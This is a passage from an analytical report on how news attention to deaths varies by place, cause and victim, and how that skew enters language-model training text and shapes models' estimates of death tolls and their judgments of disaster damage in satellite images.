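Coverage had no detectable effect on donations to two of the eight charities, and another may have lost donations on days with more coverage, perhaps because some of its regular donors gave to a rival they had seen on television. Tax rules also had a large effect. Donations rose by about 220% of the daily average on January 31, the last day for claiming the gifts against 2004 taxes, which matches the study's predicted effect of 17 extra minutes of television news. Daily records can't show how much of the increase from coverage or the tax deadline was new money and how much was gifts that people would have made later anyway.

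Differences in donations between disasters are harder to interpret. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Drives Disaster Donations* (2008), Americans gave about $1.92 billion after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami but only $150 million after the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan. The earthquake killed more than 70,000 people, and donations per death were roughly four times as high for the tsunami. The tsunami got exceptional coverage, but it also killed Western tourists, hit beaches that many Americans knew, and came in the holiday season just before a tax deadline. The earthquake came weeks after Hurricane Katrina, for which American charities raised $3.3 billion.

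The kind of story may matter as much as the amount of coverage. Brown and Wong, in *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?*, studied donations after the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar. Stories about events were strongly associated with more giving on the same day, while human-interest stories had no discernible effect. This is surprising given the identified victim effect, the tendency to give more to particular people than to anonymous victims. Perhaps event stories appeared mostly when the disaster was new and people were ready to give anyway.

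Brown and Wong also found that donations for that month's earthquake in China appeared to compete with donations for Myanmar. This is some evidence that attention to one disaster can reduce private giving to the victims of another.

### Humanitarian funding in 2026

The office that Eisensee and Strömberg studied no longer exists. USAID merged it into a new Bureau for Humanitarian Assistance in 2020, and the State Department took over USAID's remaining programmes in July 2025. Americans also rely much less on the evening news than they did in 2002. The study is still good evidence that coverage can influence official relief, but its estimates may not apply to current decisions.

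Humanitarian funding has also fallen sharply. The *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025 Monthly Updates* (2025), from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, put the year's requirements at $45.4 billion. By the end of October donors had provided $10.6 billion, or 23%, which was 43% less than at the same point in 2024. ALNAP's *Launch of the Global Humanitarian Assistance report (GHA) 2026* (2026) describes 2025 as the second consecutive year of unprecedented decline.

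The UN then lowered its request to $33 billion for 2026, to help 135 million of the 239 million people in need, and gave priority to $23 billion of that for 87 million people (OCHA, *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026*, 2025). A smaller request raises the percentage funded even if donors give no more. For example, $12 billion is 26% of the 2025 requirements but 36% of the 2026 request.

Reports disagree about how much of the 2026 request donors have met. On December 7, 2026, Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) put the share at about 71%, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) put it at 45%. They may be using different totals, since 45% of the full $33 billion is about $15 billion, or 65% of the priority $23 billion. The UN refugee agency had raised a smaller share of its own target by November, $2.9 billion of $8.5 billion,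 according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

Humanitarian agencies reached 95 million people under the 2026 plan, but 31 million with severe needs received no aid, according to allAfrica's *Humanitarians Seek $37 Billion for Aid Operations in 2027* (2026). Such shortages could make news coverage matter more, because more crises would be borderline cases for aid, or less, if donors have already committed most of the remaining money.

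The amounts requested per person vary widely between crises. In allAfrica's *'Life By Life'* (2025), the 2026 requests include $4.1 billion for 3 million people in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, about $1,370 each, and $2.9 billion for 20 million people in Sudan, about $145 each. The five largest requests for 2027 again include both, along with Syria, Syrian refugees and Ukraine. The Democratic Republic of Congo, where Ebola has killed more than 6,000 people, is not among them.

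The first comparison doesn't establish an effect of attention, even though the war in Gaza has had far more Western news coverage than the war in Sudan. It compares requests for aid, which depend on what aid workers think people need, what it costs to deliver and whom they can reach. Gaza's destruction has left most of its people dependent on aid for nearly everything. A better test would compare coverage with the share of each request that donors paid. Even then, the worst crises might attract both reporters and money, so researchers would need an event like the Olympics to separate the effect of news from the effect of need.

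## Whether unequal attention expresses unequal worth

In October 1984, Polish secret police abducted and beat Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest who supported the Solidarity trade union, and threw him into a reservoir. Over the next 18 months, the New York Times ran 78 articles about the murder and the trial of the killers. In *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky (1988) compared this with the coverage of 100 priests, nuns and other religious workers murdered in Latin America by agents of American client states, who together got 57 articles. They calculated that the American media valued Popiełuszko 137 to 179 times as much as one of these victims.

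Writers disagree about whether differences in news attention per death show that people value some lives more than others. Some think the differences mainly reflect what surprises people, or whom they may reasonably care about most.

### Worthy and unworthy victims

Herman and Chomsky judge which victims the media treat as worthy by the amount and kind of attention and indignation their deaths receive. By worth they mean usefulness to powerful interests at home, not what an editor would say a life is worth. A murder by an enemy government helps justify policies against it, while a murder by an ally is embarrassing. News companies depend on wealthy owners, advertisers and official sources, so in the early 1980s a story about political prisoners in Turkey, an American ally, was harder to research and brought more complaints than one about prisoners in Poland. On their account, nobody has to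 give orders to produce this pattern, and journalists may not notice it.

The lower ratio, 137, comes from dividing 78 articles by the 0.57 articles that each Latin American victim got on average. That average hides large differences:

| Victims | Number | New York Times articles | Articles per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerzy Popiełuszko, Poland | 1 | 78 | 78 |
| Archbishop Óscar Romero, El Salvador | 1 | 16 | 16 |
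| American churchwomen, El Salvador | 4 | 26 | 6.5 |
| Religious workers, Guatemala, 1980–85 | 23 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Religious victims, Latin America, 1964–78 | 72 | 8 | 0.1 |

Romero, an archbishop, got 144 times as many articles as the average victim in the last row, although agents of a client state killed all of them. Rank therefore made as much difference within the "unworthy" group as politics supposedly made between the groups. But politics may still explain why Romero got only a fifth of the coverage that a parish priest got.

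Herman and Chomsky reject distance as an explanation, because Poland is farther from the United States than Central America is and had weaker business and cultural links with it. They concede that a quick trial, which American reporters could attend, "somewhat inflated" Popiełuszko's coverage. Almost none of the Latin American murders led to a trial.

The journalist Nicholas Lemann offered another explanation in a review of the book. He argued that the press follows only a few subjects at a time and happened to be following Poland in 1984. Chomsky (1989), in *Necessary Illusions*, replied that, excluding coverage of the murders themselves, the New York Times index had slightly more on El Salvador in 1980 than on Poland in the year from August 1984. This doesn't settle the matter, because Romero died in March 1980. Most of that year's coverage came after his death, so it isn't evidence of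 how closely the press was following El Salvador when he died. His reply also leaves out Guatemala and the 72 earlier victims.

In *Precariousness and Grievability* (2015), an extract from the book *Frames of War*, the philosopher Judith Butler argues that war divides populations into those who are grievable, meaning that the loss of their lives would count as a loss, and those who are not. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American media gave the victims' names, showed their pictures and told their stories. Butler says there was much less public grieving for victims who were not American, and none for illegal workers.

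Butler focuses on which deaths people can experience as losses at all, and argues that this depends on how they already interpret the world. Butler takes up the anthropologist Talal Asad's question of why suicide bombing horrifies people when killing by a state often does not. The studies of Gaza and Chicago fit this account better than article counts do, because they found the clearest differences in whose lives journalists described. However, Butler's account doesn't predict how large any difference should be, and restricted access or short-staffed newsrooms could produce some of the same differences.

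Neither account of worth explains much about natural disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg included formal alliance with the United States in one of their regressions and found no significant effect on coverage or relief. This is a weak test of Herman and Chomsky's theory, partly because the regression compared each country only with itself over time, so it relied on the few countries whose alliance status changed, such as Iran in 1979. An earthquake also does little to discredit an enemy government, so it is unclear what the theory predicts about coverage of one.

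### News as surprise

Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, compared an editor to someone turning the dial of a radio, and listed 12 factors that make an event stand out. Among other things, an event stands out if it is unexpected or rare, negative, culturally close or easy to interpret, or if it involves powerful countries, powerful people or named individuals. A high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. For example, a distant event without famous people has to be very negative to stand out.

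Information theory has a standard measure of surprise, the negative logarithm of an event's probability:

surprise = −log₂(probability)

The unit of surprise is the bit. An event that is certain has 0 bits of surprise, one with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

A newspaper that printed only what its readers couldn't have guessed would report every terrorist attack and no ordinary death from heart disease, even if its editors valued all the victims equally. According to Our World in Data, nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and the 16 terrorism deaths of 2023 came from seven incidents. Somebody in the United States is practically certain to die of heart disease today, so the surprise is −log₂(1) = 0 bits. If the seven terrorist incidents fell on different days, the probability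 of one on any given day was 7 ÷ 365 = 0.019, and the surprise is −log₂(0.019) = 5.7 bits.

The same calculation doesn't explain the attention homicide gets. The United States had about 22,400 homicides in 2023, or 61 a day, so the news that one happened somewhere in the country also carries practically 0 bits. Yet the New York Times gave homicide about 450 times as much attention per death as heart disease. Surprise can explain this only if the event is defined more narrowly, such as a homicide in a particular town. In a town that has one homicide every five years, the probability on any day is 1 in 1,826 and the surprise is 10.8 bits.

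Another way to do the calculation is to pick one of the year's 3.09 million deaths at random and ask how surprising its cause is.

| Cause | Share of all US deaths, 2023 | Surprise | New York Times articles per 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 22% | 2.2 bits | 0.64 |
| Homicide | 0.7% | 7.1 bits | 289 |
| Terrorism | 0.0005% | 17.6 bits | about 176,000 |

A terrorism death is more surprising than one from heart disease and got more attention, as expected, but it is only eight times as surprising and got about 275,000 times as much attention. Rarity also can't be the main reason homicide got around 50 times as much attention per death as influenza and pneumonia. Those diseases killed about twice as many Americans as homicide did, which makes a homicide just one bit more surprising.

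Rarity also fails to explain why famine gets so little coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg's data contain 102 volcanic eruptions and only 38 food shortages, yet the networks were ten times as likely to cover an eruption as a food shortage. Galtung and Ruge offer a better explanation, based on how long an event takes to unfold, which they call frequency. A murder happens between one day's newspaper and the next, so a reporter can tell the whole story at once. A process that takes months goes unreported unless it reaches a dramatic climax. Eisensee and Strömberg quote Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID, as saying that famines and wars have "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes.

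In *Patterns of Deviance in Crime News*, Pritchard and Hughes (1997) compared homicides in Milwaukee with their coverage in two newspapers to test whether unusualness or other factors better explained newsworthiness. A homicide was more newsworthy if a victim or suspect was white, if the suspect was male, or if the victim was a woman, a child or an elderly person. They concluded that statistical unusualness may matter much less than commonly assumed.

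According to Press Gazette, a trade publication, the researcher Gekoski interviewed British tabloid journalists about which murders they cover. Murders of "undeserving" victims in "commonplace circumstances" attracted little attention unless a serial killer committed them. These victims included prostitutes, drug users and homeless people. An unusual killer could therefore make up for the victim's low status, as Galtung and Ruge's theory predicts, but the journalists still treated some victims as less deserving to begin with.

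Some differences in coverage don't look like judgments of worth. *Newspaper reporting and the public construction of homicide* found that newspapers were highly likely to report killings of young children but not of infants. This is unlikely to mean that journalists value a toddler's life more than a baby's.

Surprise may account for part of the gap in coverage between continents, because the 45-to-1 ratio for Africa and Europe doesn't adjust for how often each continent has disasters. If deadly floods were eight times as common in Africa as in Europe, each African flood would be 3 bits less surprising. Nobody has measured how much coverage a bit of surprise adds, so the share of the gap due to surprise is unknown.

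But rarity can't explain Fetzer and Garg's finding that German media responded more strongly to storms in Italy than in Bangladesh, while Indian media responded more strongly to storms in Bangladesh. Deadly storms are more common in Bangladesh, so if rarity drove coverage, German and Indian media alike would have responded more strongly to the Italian storms.

Galtung and Ruge's full list can fit this result because it includes cultural closeness, but a list of 12 factors that can compensate for one another can fit almost any result. *International News*, a critique in the Journal of Peace Research, argues that the theory as a whole may be impossible to disprove, and that most tests of it neglect data from outside the media. Galtung and Ruge's own test used 1,262 items from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. It had no record of events that the newspapers ignored,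 so it couldn't show whether rare events were more likely to be reported.

Galtung did not think that explaining the pattern excused it. In Transcend's *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later* (2020), he calls the result a systemic bias between powerful countries and the rest, in which elite people can make news with a royal birth while most people make it only through a catastrophe.

### Nearness, prevention and blame

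Readers might also have good reasons to pay unequal attention. They have relatives and friends in some places and not others, they can vote out their own government but not a foreign one, and they may want to know who is responsible for a death so that similar deaths can be prevented. None of these reasons requires them to think a stranger's life is worth less.

In a 1759 passage that Harper's reprinted as *Adam Smith on the Nature of Human Virtue* (2008), Adam Smith described how little a person's attention to other people may reflect the worth he gives their lives. Smith imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on how fragile life is, and goes back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he wouldn't sleep that night. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred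 million strangers to save the finger. Smith argues that our feelings are selfish, but that we act on conscience, through which we see that we are "but one of the multitude".

An observer who judged the man's values by his lost sleep would conclude that he ranks one finger above a hundred million lives, and would wrongly expect him to sacrifice those lives to save it. But Smith asks only whether the man would sacrifice the strangers, not whether he would give up his evening or a week's income to help the survivors. Attention could matter a good deal to that second decision.

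Nearness to the audience fits much of the evidence on which places get coverage. Outlets in every region gave extra attention to their own region's disasters, and coverage responded more strongly to deaths when two countries had many Facebook friendships between them. If people everywhere had a local press that did this, someone would report every death, but poor countries have fewer and smaller news organisations. The study of critical events in 2020 also found that American coverage increased with a country's income. A reader with relatives in Italy has a reason to read about an Italian flood, but it is harder to see why a reader with no ties to either of two countries should care more about the richer one.

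The idea that people attend to deaths they can prevent fits news coverage worst. It would favour coverage of heart disease over terrorism, because readers can do more about their own risk of heart disease. It would also favour coverage of famines over earthquakes, because most people who die in an earthquake are dead before the first report, while a famine may leave months in which food aid could save lives.

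Blame explains why homicide gets so much more attention than influenza, since a homicide has a culprit and usually a trial. Galtung and Ruge likewise thought that editors prefer events they can present as the acts of particular people. But blame doesn't explain the attention volcanoes get, because nobody causes eruptions. By contrast, governments and armies often cause famines, or at least fail to prevent them.

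### Relief decisions

An editor can say that a newspaper is for its readers, but an official who distributes disaster relief has a different job. According to Eisensee and Strömberg, American relief required that a disaster be too big for the affected community to cope with, that representatives of the victims want help, and that responding be in the interest of the US government. The third condition leaves room for partiality towards allies, but none of the three concerns whether the disaster is surprising or what else is on television.

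A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one at another time to have the same chance of relief. The Games don't make the victims more distant, their deaths less preventable or anyone less to blame. The best excuse is that officials in a democracy respond to voters, who know about foreign disasters mainly from the news, so they indirectly respond to the news too. Eisensee and Strömberg point out that insulating officials from this pressure would make policy more stable but make them less accountable.

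The Olympic effect is still poor evidence that officials rank some lives above others. The American ambassador to India declared a storm there a disaster in 1998 but made no declaration for a similar one in 1999, which is no reason to think he had stopped valuing Indians. Officials can treat people unequally, with serious consequences, without believing that some are worth less than others.

### What coverage can teach a learner

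Suppose two floods each kill 100 people, but one gets 12 times as much coverage as the other. Suppose also that attention per death equals the worth editors give the victims, multiplied by how surprising the flood is to readers and by how close readers feel to the place. The table gives three invented explanations for the difference in coverage. Each number is the ratio of the better-covered flood's value to the other's.

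| Explanation | Worth | Surprise | Closeness | Attention per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives count equally | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Only worth differs | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| The neglected victims count double | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

All three fit the coverage perfectly. A million more articles would make the estimate of 12 more precise but would not show how to divide it among the three causes, because there is one equation and three unknowns. This is true for any learner, including a language model.

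Coverage data can still rule out some explanations. The Milwaukee study makes it unlikely that rarity alone determines which murders get reported, and the opposite preferences of German and Indian media rule out a single ranking of countries that all editors share. To isolate the effect of worth, a learner would need cases in which surprise, closeness, access and blame are the same and only the victims differ, but such cases are rare. It could also use other evidence, such as editors' explanations of their decisions, laws, moral arguments, or cases where someone had to choose which group to save.

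A learner that has formed a definite ranking of lives after reading the news must therefore have got part of that ranking elsewhere, either from such evidence or by assuming that people write most about what they value most.

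## How coverage enters training text and shapes beliefs about deaths

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, found that news articles make up 9% of the text in a cleaned collection of web pages from Common Crawl. This public web archive supplies most of the text in openly documented training collections. Removing junk pages and repeated text cut the collection from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. The researchers then used a small language model to label each page by topic and format. For example, a newspaper report of a murder would typically be labeled "crime and law" by topic and "news article" by format. The true share of journalism is somewhat higher than 9%, because newspaper interviews count as transcripts, and long features and obituaries as nonfiction.

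### What quality filters keep

Many developers then keep only the pages that a program scores as high quality. Wettig and colleagues tested two such filters, each of which kept about 15% of the text. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages on their educational value, while the DCLM filter scores them on how closely they resemble a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives percentages of all tokens.

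| Kind of page | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Encyclopedic articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Any format, topic health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Any format, topic crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Before filtering, the collection has 1.4 times as much news as encyclopedic and academic text combined. After filtering, it has more encyclopedic and academic text than news, by a factor of 3.7 with FineWeb-Edu and 3.0 with DCLM. FineWeb-Edu also raises the ratio of health pages to crime pages from 2.1 to 6.5, while DCLM barely changes it, to 2.3. A developer's choice of filter could therefore affect how much the training text covers homicide relative to heart disease. But these topics are broad, and many health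 pages are about diets and many legal pages have nothing to do with killing.

A filter can cut the amount of news without making attention per death more even. If it discards half of all news articles at random, an earthquake keeps the same lead over a drought in attention per death. The remaining news is also plentiful, since a 3.9% share of a 15-trillion-token training run is 585 billion tokens, enough for hundreds of millions of articles.

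The 9% is an average over all subjects, and the share of news must be much higher for some deaths than for others. People write about heart disease in textbooks, medical journals, patient leaflets and mortality tables, so training text includes a great deal about it that no editor selected for novelty. A landslide that killed 40 people in Nepal may appear only in a few news reports and an aid agency's bulletin. Text other than news can therefore correct the skew between causes of death more easily than the skew between places or between single disasters.

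Fiction also distorts how people die. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compares American mortality statistics with the causes of death recorded in Cinemorgue, a public wiki about deaths on screen. It finds 1,250 on-screen deaths from accidents, 648 from heart disease, 297 from cancer, 72 from strokes and none from diabetes. In the United States in 2023, heart disease killed about three times as many people as accidents did. The DCLM filter nearly triples the share of creative writing, so a filter that removes news can introduce a different distortion.

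All these figures describe a research collection. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish similar breakdowns, and they may change the mix on purpose. Wettig and colleagues mention that Meta used a classifier to reduce over-represented kinds of text in the training data for Llama 3.

### Countries and languages

English dominates most training collections. Nemkova cites a 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues of C4, an early web collection, and argues that training text and the news database GDELT are both skewed toward English. GDELT has very little reporting in Bambara, Hausa, Tigrinya or Burmese. A massacre in northern Nigeria may get thorough coverage in Hausa and still reach a language model only through a few short reports in English. Nemkova's ratios also measure the volume of coverage, not its depth, so ten brief reports count for more than one long investigation.

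Wikipedia has no limit on airtime, and developers often add it to their training text separately, but its coverage of disasters is also uneven. Lorini (2020), in *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia*, found that the English edition covers disasters with many deaths well, but that its coverage of floods favours rich, English-speaking countries, particularly the United States and Canada. Floods in the poorest countries and in South America get much less coverage than those in middle-income countries. Wikipedia's editors need published sources, so it presumably has some of the same gaps as the news.

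### War deaths in one training collection

It is not clear that anyone has measured attention per death in a training collection. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the data needed to do so for 34 countries. It lists the number of deaths in organised violence between 1989 and 2024, and the number of times that seven kinds of phrase about war occur in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. For Yemen, the phrases include "war in Yemen", "Yemen war" and "airstrikes in Yemen". The paper does not divide the phrase counts by the deaths. The table in this report does so for the nine of these countries that had a war between 2014 and 2023.

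| Country | Deaths, 1989–2024 | War phrases in Dolma | Phrases per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 127,241 | 1,984,053 | 15.6 |
| Ukraine | 245,068 | 1,218,636 | 5.0 |
| Libya | 14,003 | 61,003 | 4.4 |
| Yemen | 62,779 | 187,515 | 3.0 |
| Syria | 413,311 | 389,904 | 0.94 |
| Philippines | 21,513 | 9,161 | 0.43 |
| Somalia | 64,575 | 21,210 | 0.33 |
| Turkey | 32,084 | 8,088 | 0.25 |
| Nigeria | 73,822 | 10,826 | 0.15 |

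Iraq has about 100 times as many phrases per death as Nigeria. Across the nine countries, the number of phrases still tends to rise with the number of deaths, with a rank correlation of about 0.65.

Much of the gap may come from the choice of phrases. "Iraq war" is the usual name of a war, but people writing about the violence in Nigeria are more likely to name Boko Haram. The phrases use country names rather than adjectives, so "Syrian civil war" does not count. "Iran-Iraq war" probably counts towards Iraq, although that war ended in 1988 and its deaths are not in the table.

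Yemen and Somalia make a fairer comparison, because writers describe both conflicts in similar words and the death tolls are almost equal. The counted phrases appear about nine times as often for Yemen. Timing could explain even this gap, since Somalia's war began much earlier and many of its victims died before most of today's web existed. Attention per death in training text seems to vary by a factor of ten or more between wars, but this estimate comes from a rough count of a few phrases in one collection.

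### Removing copied stories

Developers remove repeated text because it wastes computing power and makes models more likely to memorise it. Removing it could reduce the skew towards famous disasters, which leave many copies of the same agency reports.

In an invented example, an earthquake and a famine each kill 1,000 people. The web has 5,000 pages about the earthquake and 100 about the famine, so the earthquake gets 50 times as many pages per death. The earthquake pages are 1,550 original articles and 50 agency stories that each appear on 69 websites (3,450 pages). The famine pages are 76 original articles and 4 agency stories that each appear on 6 websites (24 pages). A program then keeps one copy of each agency story, which leaves 1,600 earthquake pages and 80 famine pages and lowers the ratio to 20 to 1.

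| | Pages before | Pages after | Pages per death after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 5,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| Famine | 100 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Ratio | 50 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

The ratio falls to 20 to 1 because copying had inflated the earthquake's coverage more than the famine's. It would rise if the famine's coverage relied more on agency reports. If all 100 famine pages were copies of 4 agency stories, the program would leave only 4 pages, and the ratio would be 1,600 ÷ 4, or 400 to 1. This is quite plausible, given how much outlets depend on news agencies for distant disasters. Programs also differ in what they treat as a copy. One that looks only for exact repeats would keep every version of an agency story that an editor had reworded.

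### Predicting text and estimating deaths

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that comes next, and the most probable text is often not about the most probable event. Suppose a model has to continue New York Times articles that are about either heart disease or homicide, and the opening gives no clue which. In Our World in Data's count for 2023, 436 articles were about heart disease and 6,469 about homicide, which is 93.7% of the total. The penalty in training is the surprise of the real continuation, −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. If the model predicts homicide with probability p, then

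average penalty = −0.937 × log₂(p) − 0.063 × log₂(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.937 ÷ p = 0.063 ÷ (1 − p), so the penalty is smallest when p = 0.937. This is the share of *articles* about homicide, and predicting it gives an average penalty of 0.34 bits. A model that instead predicted homicide's share of deaths from these two causes, only 3.2%, would have an average penalty of 4.7 bits, so training would push its predictions away from the true death rates when continuing such articles.

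In a mortality table headed "Leading causes of death, United States, 2023", the first entry is heart disease, and a model that predicted homicide there would incur a large training loss. Since the model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, it can learn both patterns without conflict. It can predict murder for nearly every unexplained death in a news story and still give the correct table when someone asks what Americans die from.

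A model's continuation of a news story is therefore poor evidence of what it has learned about death rates. It shows which deaths the model is likely to mention in that kind of text. A base model that wrote about heart attacks in proportion to their frequency would imitate a newspaper less accurately without having learned any more about death rates.

The same reasoning explains the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme found by counting words. Direct statements of ordinary facts may help language models overcome this bias, and such statements are easy to find for American death rates. Public health agencies publish the rates every year, and journalists who complain about skewed coverage repeat them.

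### Events that few people write about

Coverage is more likely to distort a model's answers when the facts appear too rarely in its training text for it to learn them. Chen and colleagues tested how a model's knowledge of a disaster depends on how often the disaster is mentioned in the training text. They scored two models from OLMo-2, a family whose training text is public, on 43 disasters between 2011 and 2024. The score combined whether a model linked a description of the disaster to the right place, whether it assigned a higher probability to the true opening of the Wikipedia article than to an altered version, and how many of five factual questions it answered correctly.

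The models scored higher on questions about disasters that their training text mentioned more often, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger. Frequency may not fully explain this, since a much-discussed disaster probably also has longer and clearer articles about it. The questions covered each disaster's date, cause, scale, worst-hit locality and one other detail, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model got the death toll wrong.

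What a model answers when it does not know a death toll matters too. One might expect it to underestimate deaths that got little coverage, but it could easily do the opposite. Imagine 100 airstrikes. Ninety of them kill 2 people each and get one news report each, while ten kill 50 people each and get 30 reports each. The average toll per airstrike is

(90 × 2 + 10 × 50) ÷ 100 = 6.8

The average toll per news report is

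(90 × 2 + 300 × 50) ÷ 390 = 38.9

If a model has not retained information about a particular airstrike and instead gives a figure typical of such reports, it would estimate about 39 deaths. That is more than five times the average toll and nearly 20 times the toll of the small airstrikes it is least likely to have retained.

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, found errors of this kind in GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They selected Israeli airstrikes in Gaza and Turkish airstrikes against Kurdish targets from a conflict database and repeatedly asked the model how many people each one had killed. They compared its answers in Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli airstrikes, and in Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish ones.

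The model's death estimates were 34% lower (±11 percentage points) in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked, or about 66 deaths in Hebrew or Turkish for every 100 in Arabic or Kurdish. Denials that the airstrike had happened, and descriptions of an attack by the other side, were also more likely in the attacker's language. Differences in the amount of text cannot fully explain the gap, because Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, while Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

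Steinert and Kazenwadel then compared the answers about Gaza with Arabic news reports from the days after each airstrike. The model's figures were too high in both languages. They think the model failed to match each airstrike with its own death toll, and instead gave figures from more famous attacks or running totals for a whole war. They cite Kandpal and colleagues, who found that language models are less accurate on facts that rarely appear in their training text, and Kang and Choi, who found that models tend to produce words that often occur together, even when the resulting answer is wrong.

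On this account, the gap between languages also comes from the training text. Arabic text contains many reports of deadly attacks on Palestinians and Hebrew text contains less about them, so the model gives higher death tolls when asked in Arabic. The model could answer this way without placing any value on Israeli or Palestinian lives. A reader who relied on it would still get a different picture of the war depending on the language of the question.

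Steinert and Kazenwadel acknowledge that the two conflicts are among the most likely to show such an effect, because language divides the two sides so clearly. A simpler analysis of GPT-4 showed the same trends. Both models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones, which have learned from far more text. A chatbot that searches the web can also look up reports of a particular airstrike, but searches in Hebrew and Arabic would probably return different reports, so some of the gap could remain.

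In Nemkova's forecasts, Llama 3.3 always predicted a sharp rise in conflict deaths for little-covered countries, which is consistent with the inflated death tolls. The model may have learned about these countries mainly from reports of their worst months, since quiet months rarely make the international news. If so, models could overestimate how violent neglected places are.

### Famous disasters and satellite images

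The main experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that knowledge learned from text can change a model's judgment even when the model is given the evidence. They asked 27 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether satellite and aerial images from the 43 disasters showed damaged buildings. For each disaster, some images were taken before it, when every building was intact, and others afterwards. The researchers varied only the sentence before the question, and that sentence named a place but never mentioned a disaster.

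| Place named | Reports of damage, intact buildings | Reports of damage, damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown, which had a disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

With the same images, changing the name from an obscure place to the site of a disaster made false alarms five times as common and raised the detection of real damage by 18 percentage points. Compared with naming no place, false alarms increased most for southwestern Haiti, by 29 points, and the port of Beirut, by 26 points. The effect varied between models. GPT-6.1 Sol's false alarm rate rose from 22% to 34% when the request named the place shown, while Claude Haiku 5.5's stayed at about 1%.

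A careful analyst with a blurred image would also consider the place name, because ruined buildings are more likely where there has been an earthquake, but the models gave the name too much weight. In another test, Chen and colleagues named the place and date of the disaster, which raised false alarms by 14.5 points. When they also gave the models the true share of damaged buildings (zero for the intact scenes), the name and date still raised false alarms by 6.6 points.

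The effect depended on whether the models recognised the disaster. Chen and colleagues also used images from four disasters in 2025 and 2026, and tested each model only on those it did not recognise. Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download, false alarms fell slightly, from 5.9% to 3.6%, when the unfamiliar place and date were named. Attaching the place and date of a famous disaster to the same images raised false alarms to 23.7%. Naming a disaster that the training text hardly mentions may therefore have little effect on a model, which could lead it to miss real damage there.

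The effect also varied by language. In ten open-weight models, naming the place and date raised false alarms by 10.6 points when the question was in a language with a large Wikipedia edition, such as English or Arabic, but by only 2.1 points in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. The models may have learned less about these disasters in those four languages. They may also understand the languages less well, which would weaken the effect of any sentence.

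Several models seem to have learned when each disaster happened, not just which words go with the place. Chen and colleagues moved the date in the prompt by up to two years in either direction. Some open-weight models gave extra false alarms exactly 12 months before and after the disaster, which suggests that they had linked the place to a month but not to a year. The 13 proprietary models identified whether the disaster had already happened by a given date with an average accuracy of 96%, and they gave no extra false alarms for dates they identified as before the disaster.

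A simple classifier trained on the internal states of ten open-weight models distinguished damaged scenes from intact ones equally well with and without the place name. The information from the image was therefore still present, but the name shifted the models' answers towards damage. When the researchers stopped the models from using the name and date when processing the later text in the prompt, the extra false alarms disappeared. Telling the models to rely only on what the image showed cut the effect from 14.5 to 3.3 points, but it also lowered detection of real damage by 21 points.

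Coverage is less strongly linked to these errors than to what models know. Across the 43 disasters, the increase in false alarms had a rank correlation of 0.55 with what the models knew about each disaster, but only 0.24 with its mentions in web text and 0.26 with its death toll. With so few disasters, the two weaker correlations could be due to chance. The number of mentions may affect what a model learns, but it is evidently a poor guide to how the model will judge a particular place.

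Chen and colleagues also used 204 images of residential areas in 34 countries, none with visible damage. When no place was named, the open-weight models reported damage in 12.8% of cases. The rate fell to 3.3% when they were given the name of a country without a recent war, and rose to 15.0% with the name of a country that had had one. When the models had to guess locations and wrongly placed an image from a peaceful country in a country at war, they chose Ukraine 58% of the time, even for some images from Canada. Ukraine also appears in Dolma's war phrases far more often than most countries, but Iraq appears even more often, so the look of the buildings must also affect the guesses.

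### Vivid causes of death

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. If language models did the same, they would overestimate deaths from homicide and terrorism even if their training text contained plenty of correct statistics.

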